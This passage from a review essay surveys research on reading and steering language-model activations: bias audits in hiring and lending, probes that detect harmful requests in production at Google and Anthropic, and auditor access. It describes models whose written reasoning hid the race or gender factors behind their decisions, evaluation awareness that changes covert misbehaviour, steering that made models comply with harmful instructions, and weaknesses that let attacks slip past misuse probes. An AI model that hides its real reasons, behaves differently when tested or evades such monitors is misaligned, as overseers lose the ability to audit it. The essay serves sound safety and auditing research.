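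They suggest that the model's representation of race may be more dispersed in complex tasks and entangled with clinical concepts. If so, removing every feature that carries information about race could also remove medical information the model needs.

### Hiring with realistic prompts

The best evidence for editing activations comes from a study of hiring decisions, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

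With a simple prompt, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points in all four open models (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B). Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral's gap rose from about 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes or no.

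Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The top-10% test used an older Claude model in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps remained about as large without the diversity language from Meta's careers page, which had seemed an obvious possible cause.

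Karvonen and Marks also edited the open models' activations. They used a separate set of artificial decision scenarios to compute one difference in means for race and another for gender.

Karvonen and Marks then used ACE to set the value along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. For example, if activations average 4 along the race direction for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates, the edit sets every activation's value along that direction to 3. They applied the edit to every token at every layer. Setting the value to zero instead, as ordinary projection does, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

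With the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and never above 2.5. The anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompt, so the experiment compares instructions alone with instructions plus editing. It used four instructions written by hand, and a better one might have worked. Still, an employer who had tested one of these instructions on a simple prompt would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

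The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one. MMLU wouldn't detect side effects such as the shifts in political opinion that Siu and colleagues found.

Comparing a model's answers on matched résumés was enough to detect this bias without using activations, provided the prompt was realistic. But the models' explanations left out the reason for each decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its written reasoning never acknowledged either.

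Activations were more useful for working out why a decision changed. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Editing the race and gender directions, which came from data unrelated to colleges, removed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, not just responding to views about the colleges themselves. Comparing answers alone could hardly have separated these two explanations.

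### Do the directions transfer?

Nguyen and Tan (2025) found much weaker transfer in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on made-up university and job applications. Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, the opposite of the bias in Karvonen and Marks's study.

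Instructions to be fair often increased bias. Nguyen and Tan's bias score measures how much decisions vary by race for equally qualified applicants. Telling Gemma not to discriminate in admissions raised the score from 13.5 to 19.6. Other instructions brought it close to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected almost everyone. An auditor who checked the racial gap but not the acceptance rate would have mistaken this for a success.

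Nguyen and Tan looked for a set of directions in a model's activations that together represent race. They copied the part of one applicant's activation along these directions into another's, and trained the directions until the decision changed as if the applicants had swapped names. The best results for Gemma came from a 500-dimensional subspace of its 2,048-dimensional activations. Replacing each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over many applicants cut the bias by 37–57%. A subspace found using admissions decisions also worked for hiring, but changing the format of the prompt or stating race explicitly could make the method fail.

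Karvonen and Marks's single direction for race transferred well, while Nguyen and Tan's 500 dimensions transferred poorly. Nguyen and Tan searched for whatever changed the decision under one prompt format, so some of their dimensions may be specific to that format. Karvonen and Marks averaged activations over all tokens and edited every layer, which may have given them a more general direction. Their models were also several times larger. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

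### When approval rates are equal

In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for bias in a model whose decisions already seemed fair. They gave the model, Gemma-3 12B, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of White or Black Americans. It approved 27.27% of the applications with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The decision changed with the name in just 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other.

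The average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end of the model. Tripathy and Buckmann added this difference to the activations for approved applications with White-associated names. Adding it at the highest strength in some middle layers turned nearly all of these approvals into denials. The reverse intervention had much less effect. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model suppresses its racial associations without eliminating them, and that auditing outputs is therefore insufficient.

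The experiment shows that pushing along this direction can change the decision. It is weaker evidence that race would affect real applicants, because the strongest push was 40 times the average difference made by an actual name change. A single name change had almost no effect on approval rates.

As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race. These flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same strengths changed the model's activations less. Placebo vectors scaled to the same length would have been a fairer control.

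The results also differed between models. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on applicants with Black-associated names, the opposite of the result in Gemma-3. Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving coherent answers before its decisions changed reliably. A hidden prejudice against Black borrowers would fit the Gemma-3 result but not the Qwen one.

Ahsan and Wallace's steering experiment needs similar caution. Strengthening the SAE feature for Black identity raised the share of patients whom the models judged likely to become belligerent by 51 and 80 percentage points. Features for White identity changed it by −1 and 9 points. The association is disturbing, and the models' explanations never mentioned race. But the researchers chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "Yes" answers, so the size of the effect doesn't measure how much a patient's race affects the models' answers in ordinary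 use.

A better test is whether ordinary text can produce the effect that steering predicts. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) did this test for credit scoring in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They removed gender from loan applications, steered the models along a gender vector, and measured how fast the predicted probability of bad credit changed. They then compared this rate with the results of two tests that changed only the text. The table gives the effects in percentage points. A negative number means the model rated men as the worse risk.

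| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Names used by only one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.66 | 1.10 | −1.84 |

Llama looked almost unbiased when researchers changed the stated gender, but steering suggested a larger effect, which tests with strongly gendered names then reproduced. Steering is therefore useful for choosing which black-box tests to run. The match was weaker when Cyberey and colleagues included all names that belong to one sex at least 90% of the time, as Llama's gap was then only 1.26 points. The steering score is also a slope that depends on how the researchers scale the vector, so −5.11 does not measure the gap between real men and women.

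The effect of steering also depends on the texts used to derive the vector. In a task about criminal trials, Cyberey and colleagues steered Saul-7B, a legal model, with a race vector derived from dialect. Steering towards the Black end of the vector raised conviction rates by about 20 percentage points. A vector derived from texts about racial identity had an effect of less than 5 points, though it came from a different layer. Stating the speaker's race in the prompt lowered convictions of Black speakers by almost 15 points. The dialect vector may carry informality or education as well as race, whereas an explicit mention of race may trigger whatever the model learned about avoiding discrimination.

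Researchers also disagree about what training does to hidden associations. According to *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), models that process images internally represent florists and nurses as female, yet at least some of them answer "male" when they have to choose. The models showed this pattern before they were trained to follow instructions. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) instead argues that alignment training increases implicit bias by making a model less aware of race. If that is right, a weak internal signal for race does not show that a model is unbiased.

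### Biases that nobody thought to look for

A concept vector can only reveal a bias that someone has chosen to look for, and the bias may not lie along one direction. Tripathy and Buckmann searched SAE features at four layers of Gemma-3 and found none that represented race, so an auditor who relied on named features would have found nothing. Yet steering along the average difference in activations changed the model's decisions. Race might be spread over many features, or their SAEs, with about 16,000 features each, might be too small to isolate it.

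Editing a model's representations of race and gender does not target biases about age, disability, religion or accent, but it may still change them. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

The more promising method so far for finding unexpected biases does not use activations. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to suggest attributes that might affect the decision, based on a small sample of applications. That model then rewrote applications to strengthen or weaken each attribute, and a statistical test was used to check whether the target model's decisions changed. The method kept only attributes that the target model rarely cited as a reason.

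The method was run on seven models, using the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study as well as loan and university applications. In hiring, it found small preferences for women and for names associated with Black Americans, mostly of 3 to 5 points. It also found effects that earlier manual audits had not covered, including a 4-point preference for Spanish speakers in QwQ-32B. Some findings may be noise, since a third of the effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The method also still depends on a language model proposing the right attribute to test.

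Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and they leave open whether a given shift is wrong. Preferring Spanish speakers makes sense for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, but it may amount to preferring an ethnic group if nobody will use Spanish on the job. The model's activations could be the same in both cases, so the auditor has to know what the job involves.

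## Can internal representations reveal harmful requests and responses?

A monitor for misuse has to assess each exchange separately, ideally before the user has read the answer, whereas an auditor looking for bias can compare thousands of matched applications before drawing a conclusion. The monitor might check the model's activations for signs that the request is harmful, that the model is about to comply, or that the response is harmful.

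Suppose someone asks for help breaking into a neighbour's email account and the model refuses. A detector of harmful requests should flag the request, but a detector of harmful responses should not flag the refusal. A prediction that the model will comply is useful only when combined with a judgement about the request, since models also comply with harmless requests.

### Recognising harm and refusing

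In 2023, Zou and colleagues looked for a concept vector for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model that is now very old. They paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used LAT on these pairs to find a vector, which classified held-out instructions as harmful or benign with over 90% accuracy.

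Zou and colleagues then altered the wording of the requests in two ways that made Vicuna more likely to comply. Vicuna complied about half the time with one alteration and nearly always with the other, but the vector's accuracy stayed above 90% with both. Accuracy should have fallen if Vicuna had complied because it no longer represented the requests as harmful, so the researchers concluded that something else must explain the compliance.

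They also used the vector to make Vicuna refuse harmful requests more reliably. Adding it to every activation might make all requests look harmful, so they also tried the piece-wise operation, which pushes each activation further toward the side of the direction it is already on. The test used 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. The table gives the average of the share of benign requests the model followed and the share of harmful requests it refused, with the two rates in brackets in that order.

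| Method | Plain prompts | First alteration | Second alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 96.7% (94 / 99) | 81.4% (98 / 65) | 56.6% (98 / 16) |
| Adding the vector | 92.5% (86 / 99) | 86.6% (95 / 78) | 86.4% (92 / 81) |
| Piece-wise operation | 93.8% (88 / 99) | 90.2% (96 / 84) | 87.2% (92 / 83) |

In the hardest setting, the piece-wise operation raised the combined rate from 56.6% to 87.2%. On plain prompts, it lowered the rate from 96.7% to 93.8%. Vicuna already refused 99% of the harmful requests there, so steering could barely improve that figure, and it doubled the share of benign requests that the model refused, from 6% to 12%.

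The combined rate also gives benign and harmful requests equal weight, although harmful ones are much rarer in ordinary use. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful, steering in the hardest setting would stop about 7 more of them and wrongly refuse about 59 more benign ones.

Refusal can also depend on concepts that have little to do with harm, such as happiness. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model normally complied with none of 500 harmful instructions, but it complied with all of them after Zou and colleagues added a vector for happiness. They didn't report whether the model's representation of harm also changed.

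A weakness of all the evidence from Vicuna is that the harmful and benign instructions came from different collections, so the vector might partly detect the style of AdvBench. Changing the wording around an instruction would leave much of that style intact.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tested this separation more directly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues recorded activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with fixed tokens added by the chat format. They averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for accepted harmless ones.

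Harm and refusal go together in both of these groups, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes: harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For each mistake, the researchers computed:

- score = cos(*h*, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(*h*, average for accepted harmless requests)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means the activation is more like those for refused harmful requests.

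At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests usually had positive scores even when the model accepted them, and harmless requests had negative scores even when it refused them. At the last token of the prompt, the signs in those cases reversed, and the score followed whether the model was about to accept or refuse. Many methods record activations at the last token of the prompt, so a probe meant to detect harmful requests could easily end up predicting refusal instead.

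The clusters show only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues designed a steering test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They took a harmless request, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The unsteered model should answer "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No".

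This test can distinguish a model that judges a request harmful from one that refuses everything, whereas in most tests the two behave the same way. Steering ordinary requests along the harmfulness direction also made the models refuse them. A general tendency to agree with whatever they read wouldn't explain those refusals.

The separation may be useful in practice. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its representation of harm. They used that representation to build a detector called Latent Guard. They report that, on harmful requests reworded in several ways, it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text.

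### Comparing probes with prompted judges

Beaglehole and colleagues tested their probes on AgentHarm, which contains tasks for AI agents, and ToxicChat, which contains prompts from chatbot users. The probes used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers compared them with language models prompted to judge the same text.

The table gives F1 scores for the three models in that order. The first two rows each show the best of four versions, so their scores are slightly inflated.

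| Detector | AgentHarm | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Best version that uses an RFM | 0.815, 0.850, 0.788 | 0.729, 0.751, 0.705 |
| Best version with only linear or logistic regression | 0.798, 0.825, 0.759 | 0.687, 0.754, 0.710 |
| LAT | 0.667, 0.595, 0.034 | 0.160, 0.324, 0.160 |
| The same model, prompted to judge | 0.575, 0.426, 0.023 | 0.426, 0.588, 0.588 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 0.127 | 0.544 |
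| ToxicChat-T5-Large | – | 0.772 |

The probes beat every prompted judge on both benchmarks. The RFM helped on AgentHarm, but ordinary linear regression was slightly better on ToxicChat for two of the three models. LAT did badly on ToxicChat, where toxicity is unlikely to be the largest source of variation between real users' prompts.

GPT-4o's score on AgentHarm is so low that it probably reflects the test more than the model's ability. If all its alarms were correct, an F1 of 0.127 would mean that it caught only 7% of the harmful tasks. A capable model that labels nearly everything safe may have been given an unsuitable prompt, and a better prompt might have closed much of the gap.

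ToxicChat-T5-Large, a text-only classifier trained specifically for ToxicChat, scored higher than any of the probes. As on HaluEval, the probes had labelled examples that GPT-4o lacked, which may explain most of their lead over GPT-4o.

### Trigger words and instruction patterns

A probe trained on harmful requests from one collection and benign requests from another can succeed by telling the collections apart instead of detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* that this can be a serious problem. They trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign examples came from the Alpaca set of general instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions.

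The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the collections used to train them. They detected between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe for the largest Llama model, trained with ForbiddenQuestions, detected only 0.4% of AdvBench and 0.5% of HarmBench, yet it wrongly flagged 5.4% of benign instructions from a new source.

A detector that guessed at random would have caught far more. One likely reason for the poor result is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists of instructions. A probe can separate the two datasets perfectly by labeling questions harmful and instructions safe. It would then label most of AdvBench safe, because AdvBench's requests are instructions.

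Several further tests point to surface features:

- A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84–100% accurate when trained and tested on the same collections, and usually above 95%.
- Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were already 94–98% accurate on those collections.
- On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time.

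In one test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests to change their structure too. The table gives accuracy on AdvBench for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign set. The correct answer for both rewritten versions is "harmless".

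| Model | Original harmful requests | Harmless words, same structure | Harmless words, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless requests that kept AdvBench's structure, but far fewer when the structure was changed. They had mostly learned to recognize the phrasing of AdvBench requests.

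Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that this failure is inherent to probing. They base this on its occurrence with three types of classifier and in every layer they tried, but all of their probes learned from harmful requests in one style and benign requests in another, with no harmless examples that looked like attacks. Nothing in the training data penalized reliance on style, so changing the classifier or the layer was unlikely to help.

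Their results also appear to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who used alarming but harmless questions from the same benchmark, XSTest, and found that the model's activations at the end of the instruction were closer to those for harmless requests. Both results could be right, because Zhao and colleagues report an average, which can be closer to harmless requests even if many individual questions aren't. They also used a different rule and looked only at questions that the model had refused.

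When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, the models were right 96.5–99.8% of the time on AdvBench and HarmBench, and almost always on benign instructions. Asking the models worked better than using the probes on these benchmarks. Beaglehole and colleagues found the reverse on ToxicChat and AgentHarm, perhaps because AdvBench's requests are so blatant that almost any judge can recognise them.

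### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published accounts of probes for monitoring misuse in January 2026. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and monitor only what the user sends. They say their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system for Claude that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and monitors the whole exchange as the model writes.

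The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, while a separate classifier model has to process the entire conversation again. Anthropic estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

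### Long prompts and conversations

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. A common type of probe scores each token and averages the scores. If the 10 tokens of a harmful passage score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average for a 50-token prompt is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. For a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, about the same as for harmless text.

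Taking the highest score instead of the average gives 5 in both cases, but a single stray high score among 900,000 harmless tokens can then cause a false alarm. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and then takes the highest of these averages.

The next table compares this probe with other probes and with two Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. The first three numeric columns show false alarms, and the last three show the share of harmful requests each detector missed.

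| Detector | False alarms: ordinary coding | False alarms: benign security questions | False alarms: long prompts | Missed: short prompts | Missed: long prompts | Missed: several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% |
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
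| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

Averaging failed almost completely on long prompts. The highest moving average caught nearly all harmful prompts, but it also raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. An attention probe, which computes one weighted average over the whole prompt, handled long prompts well only after training on them, and this took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The selected probe did nearly as well without those extra resources.

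Conversations that turn harmful gradually remain a weak point. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the probe's training data included such conversations.

The training data also included benign security questions that resemble attacks, which Wang and colleagues did not use to train their probes. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of new questions of this type, fewer than Flash did. The benchmarks differ, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 40–80% that Wang and colleagues found, but it fits the view that suitable training examples can prevent much of the reliance on trigger words.

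Kramár and colleagues ranked the detectors by a single score that combines all the errors and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.04%, Pro 2.21% and the selected probe 2.64%, where lower is better. They write that another version of their probe beats all the language models, but its score of 2.50% is worse than Flash's and Pro's. Given the large uncertainty, the probes are best described as comparable to Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

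A probe can also be combined with a language model in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the more expensive model. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could score better than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars again overlapped.

### Monitoring responses as the model writes

Cunningham and colleagues also use a cascade, but their probe has to give a score after every token of the response. The training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph and diverge later, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. To prevent this, the researchers give each position *t* a different weight in training:

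- weight at *t* = e^(*z*ₜ) / (sum of e^*z* over all positions)

Here *z* is the probe's raw score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. Scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three positions give weights of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore has little influence on training. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight, and training strongly corrects it.

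The probe was tested on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. Each detector's threshold was set so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of user conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded with the probe in place, a lower rate than with a small separate classifier and slightly higher than with one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

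Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so the probe seems to make somewhat different mistakes from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the test data, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did nearly as well.

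From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the combined system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without blocking it. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a compute overhead of about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first version. It also describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from 0.38%. However, Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, so some of the 500 refused queries may have been harmful, and nobody has published how many.

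The size of the drop also depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the earlier system refused 0.073% of production queries, and a cascade without probes refused only 0.036%. The system with probes cost about an eighth as much to run as that cascade but refused slightly more queries.

Determined adversaries can degrade all of these detectors, and Anthropic's testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system.

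Neither company's main results show how well a probe detects a type of harm missing from its training data. Zhao and colleagues found that the direction for harmfulness varies more between categories of risk than the direction for refusal does. If that also holds for larger models, a probe trained on cyberattacks may be of little use against requests about weapons, and developers will need new examples for each kind of misuse they want to detect.

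## Which methods need white-box access, and who has it?

Google DeepMind can put probes on Gemini, and Anthropic can put them on Claude, because each company runs its own model. A hospital that pays to use either model gets only text back, so it can't train a probe on the model's activations. This restriction affects some methods more than others, since reading a concept takes less access than steering, and training an adapter takes the most.

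### From text to gradients

With text alone, a customer can ask the same question ten times and compare the answers, swap the name on a résumé, or have a second model judge a response. Prompt optimisation also needs only text if the search scores only outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also classify some rarer kinds of access as black-box, such as access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) or to a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Neither exposes activations, but a helpful-only version can show whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon is capable of helping.

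Token probabilities save a lot of sampling. If a model answers "Yes" to a question one time in 1,000, someone who can only sample needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "Yes", whereas one query that returns probabilities gives the rate directly. Some versions of semantic entropy need token probabilities, as do the weighted truthfulness ratings that Zou and colleagues used.

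Difference in means, LAT, logistic probes, sparse autoencoders and the recursive feature machine need only read access to the language model's activations. The recursive feature machine uses gradients, but only those of its own small predictor, not the language model's.

Steering requires the ability to edit a model's activations while it runs. Adding a vector at layer 15, for example, means changing that layer's output before the later layers process it.

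Some methods train new components by backpropagating through the language model, which requires its gradients. LoRRA uses them to fit its adapters, and Mrykhin and Malykh used them to train the vectors they inserted into prompts. Anyone who has the weights can compute gradients and can also do everything described above.

A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. For example, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API without showing them any activations. That kind of service trains the model towards example answers. LoRRA trains it towards target activations, so customers would also need to supply a custom loss function (the formula that training minimises). Charnock and colleagues class custom loss functions as white-box access and ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, their term for partial access to internals. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box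 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put all fine-tuning above grey-box. It's therefore safer to describe access by the operations somebody can perform than by these labels.

### What it costs to use

Activations take up a lot of space. *Grounding Probes* used 15,090 labelled responses for training. If each had 300 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions would produce about 39 million residual-stream numbers per response, or 1.2 terabytes in total at two bytes per number. Averaging over the tokens and keeping one layer would reduce this to about 120 megabytes, but researchers would first have to find the right layer. The stored activations used in some of the study's control experiments were too large to release, so outsiders can't rerun those experiments from the published files.

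Reading and steering activations also require custom inference code. Ordinary serving software discards activations, and it usually processes several users' requests together, so the code must apply each steering vector only to the request it is meant for. Small numerical differences can also make a probe less accurate. *Grounding Probes* reports that AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16 when the researchers accidentally fitted a probe at one numeric precision and ran it at another.

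Each new model needs a new probe, because directions in one model's activation space have no meaning in another's. Recomputing activations for a few thousand existing texts takes under an hour on one data-centre GPU. Labelling can take much longer, because a detector of a model's own mistakes needs fresh answers from the new model, and somebody has to check which are wrong.

### Who has access now

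| | Token probabilities | Read activations | Edit activations | Train through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditor of a closed model | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, by fine-tuning |
| Ordinary API customer | On some services | No | No | On some services, by fine-tuning |

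Users of open-weight models are limited mainly by hardware. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and computing gradients requires more memory. Most experiments on representation engineering use Llama, Gemma or Qwen because anyone can inspect their internals, and we know much less about the strongest closed models.

Most of what we know about the internals of closed models comes from their developers. Anthropic has used internal representations to study evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and behave accordingly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) summarises the results for two Claude models. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes built from contrasting prompts, together with a tool that translates activations into text, and detected unspoken evaluation awareness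 at a rate of 6.5%. The model mentioned such awareness in its written reasoning only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed vectors related to evaluation awareness in both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

This is probably the best case for using activations in an audit, since asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested gives it another clue that it is. But the 6.5% figure is only as reliable as the probes and the translation tool. Siu and colleagues also found that steering often changes untargeted behaviours, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect of the vectors.

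Editing a model's written reasoning is a partial substitute that doesn't require access to activations. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, tried this on o3, an older reasoning model. Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the model's remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. This still requires more access than customers have, and removing remarks doesn't address awareness that the model never writes down.

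*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside auditors' access to model internals as "currently highly limited". According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A week is little time to collect activations, choose a layer and token, and test a probe on new data. Under the code, adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes activations and gradients where appropriate, but the code entitles outside evaluators only to "appropriate" access, without defining what that means in practice.

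### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a clean result shows only that those inputs caused no failure. Tests will miss a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger, unless they include the trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. Auditors can't rely on the model's explanations either, as Karvonen and Marks found in their résumé experiments.

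With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. They can also attack the model's activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text, or fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to see whether dangerous abilities return.

Casper and colleagues hope that reading activations can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. In their example, an auditor worries that a model will pander to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would reassure the auditor more than any number of unbiased answers.

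I find the argument about attacks and fine-tuning much more convincing than this one. Any model that can follow a political conversation almost certainly represents which side the user is on, so an auditor would hardly ever get the reassuring result of finding no such representation. An auditor who did get it might have read the wrong token, and the choice of token made a large difference in Davarmanesh and colleagues' steering tests.

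*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Black-box tests work on any model, carry less risk for the developer and measure how the system behaves. This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is insufficient. The hiring results support both views, since matched résumés exposed the bias and edited activations helped explain it.

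### Security and trade secrets

The main objection to deeper access is that it could leak the model. Suppose part of a layer multiplies a two-number activation by a secret weight matrix. An auditor who sees (1, 0) become (3, 1) and (0, 1) become (2, 5) has learned all four weights. Real layers are much bigger and include nonlinear steps, but the same principle applies, and Casper and colleagues warn that such information may let someone reconstruct parameters.

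Sharing token probabilities carries a milder version of the risk. A model's last matrix might turn 4,096 numbers into scores for 100,000 tokens. The lists of scores can then vary in only 4,096 independent ways, no matter how many prompts someone sends. A few thousand complete lists are therefore enough to reveal the width of the residual stream, which some developers keep secret.

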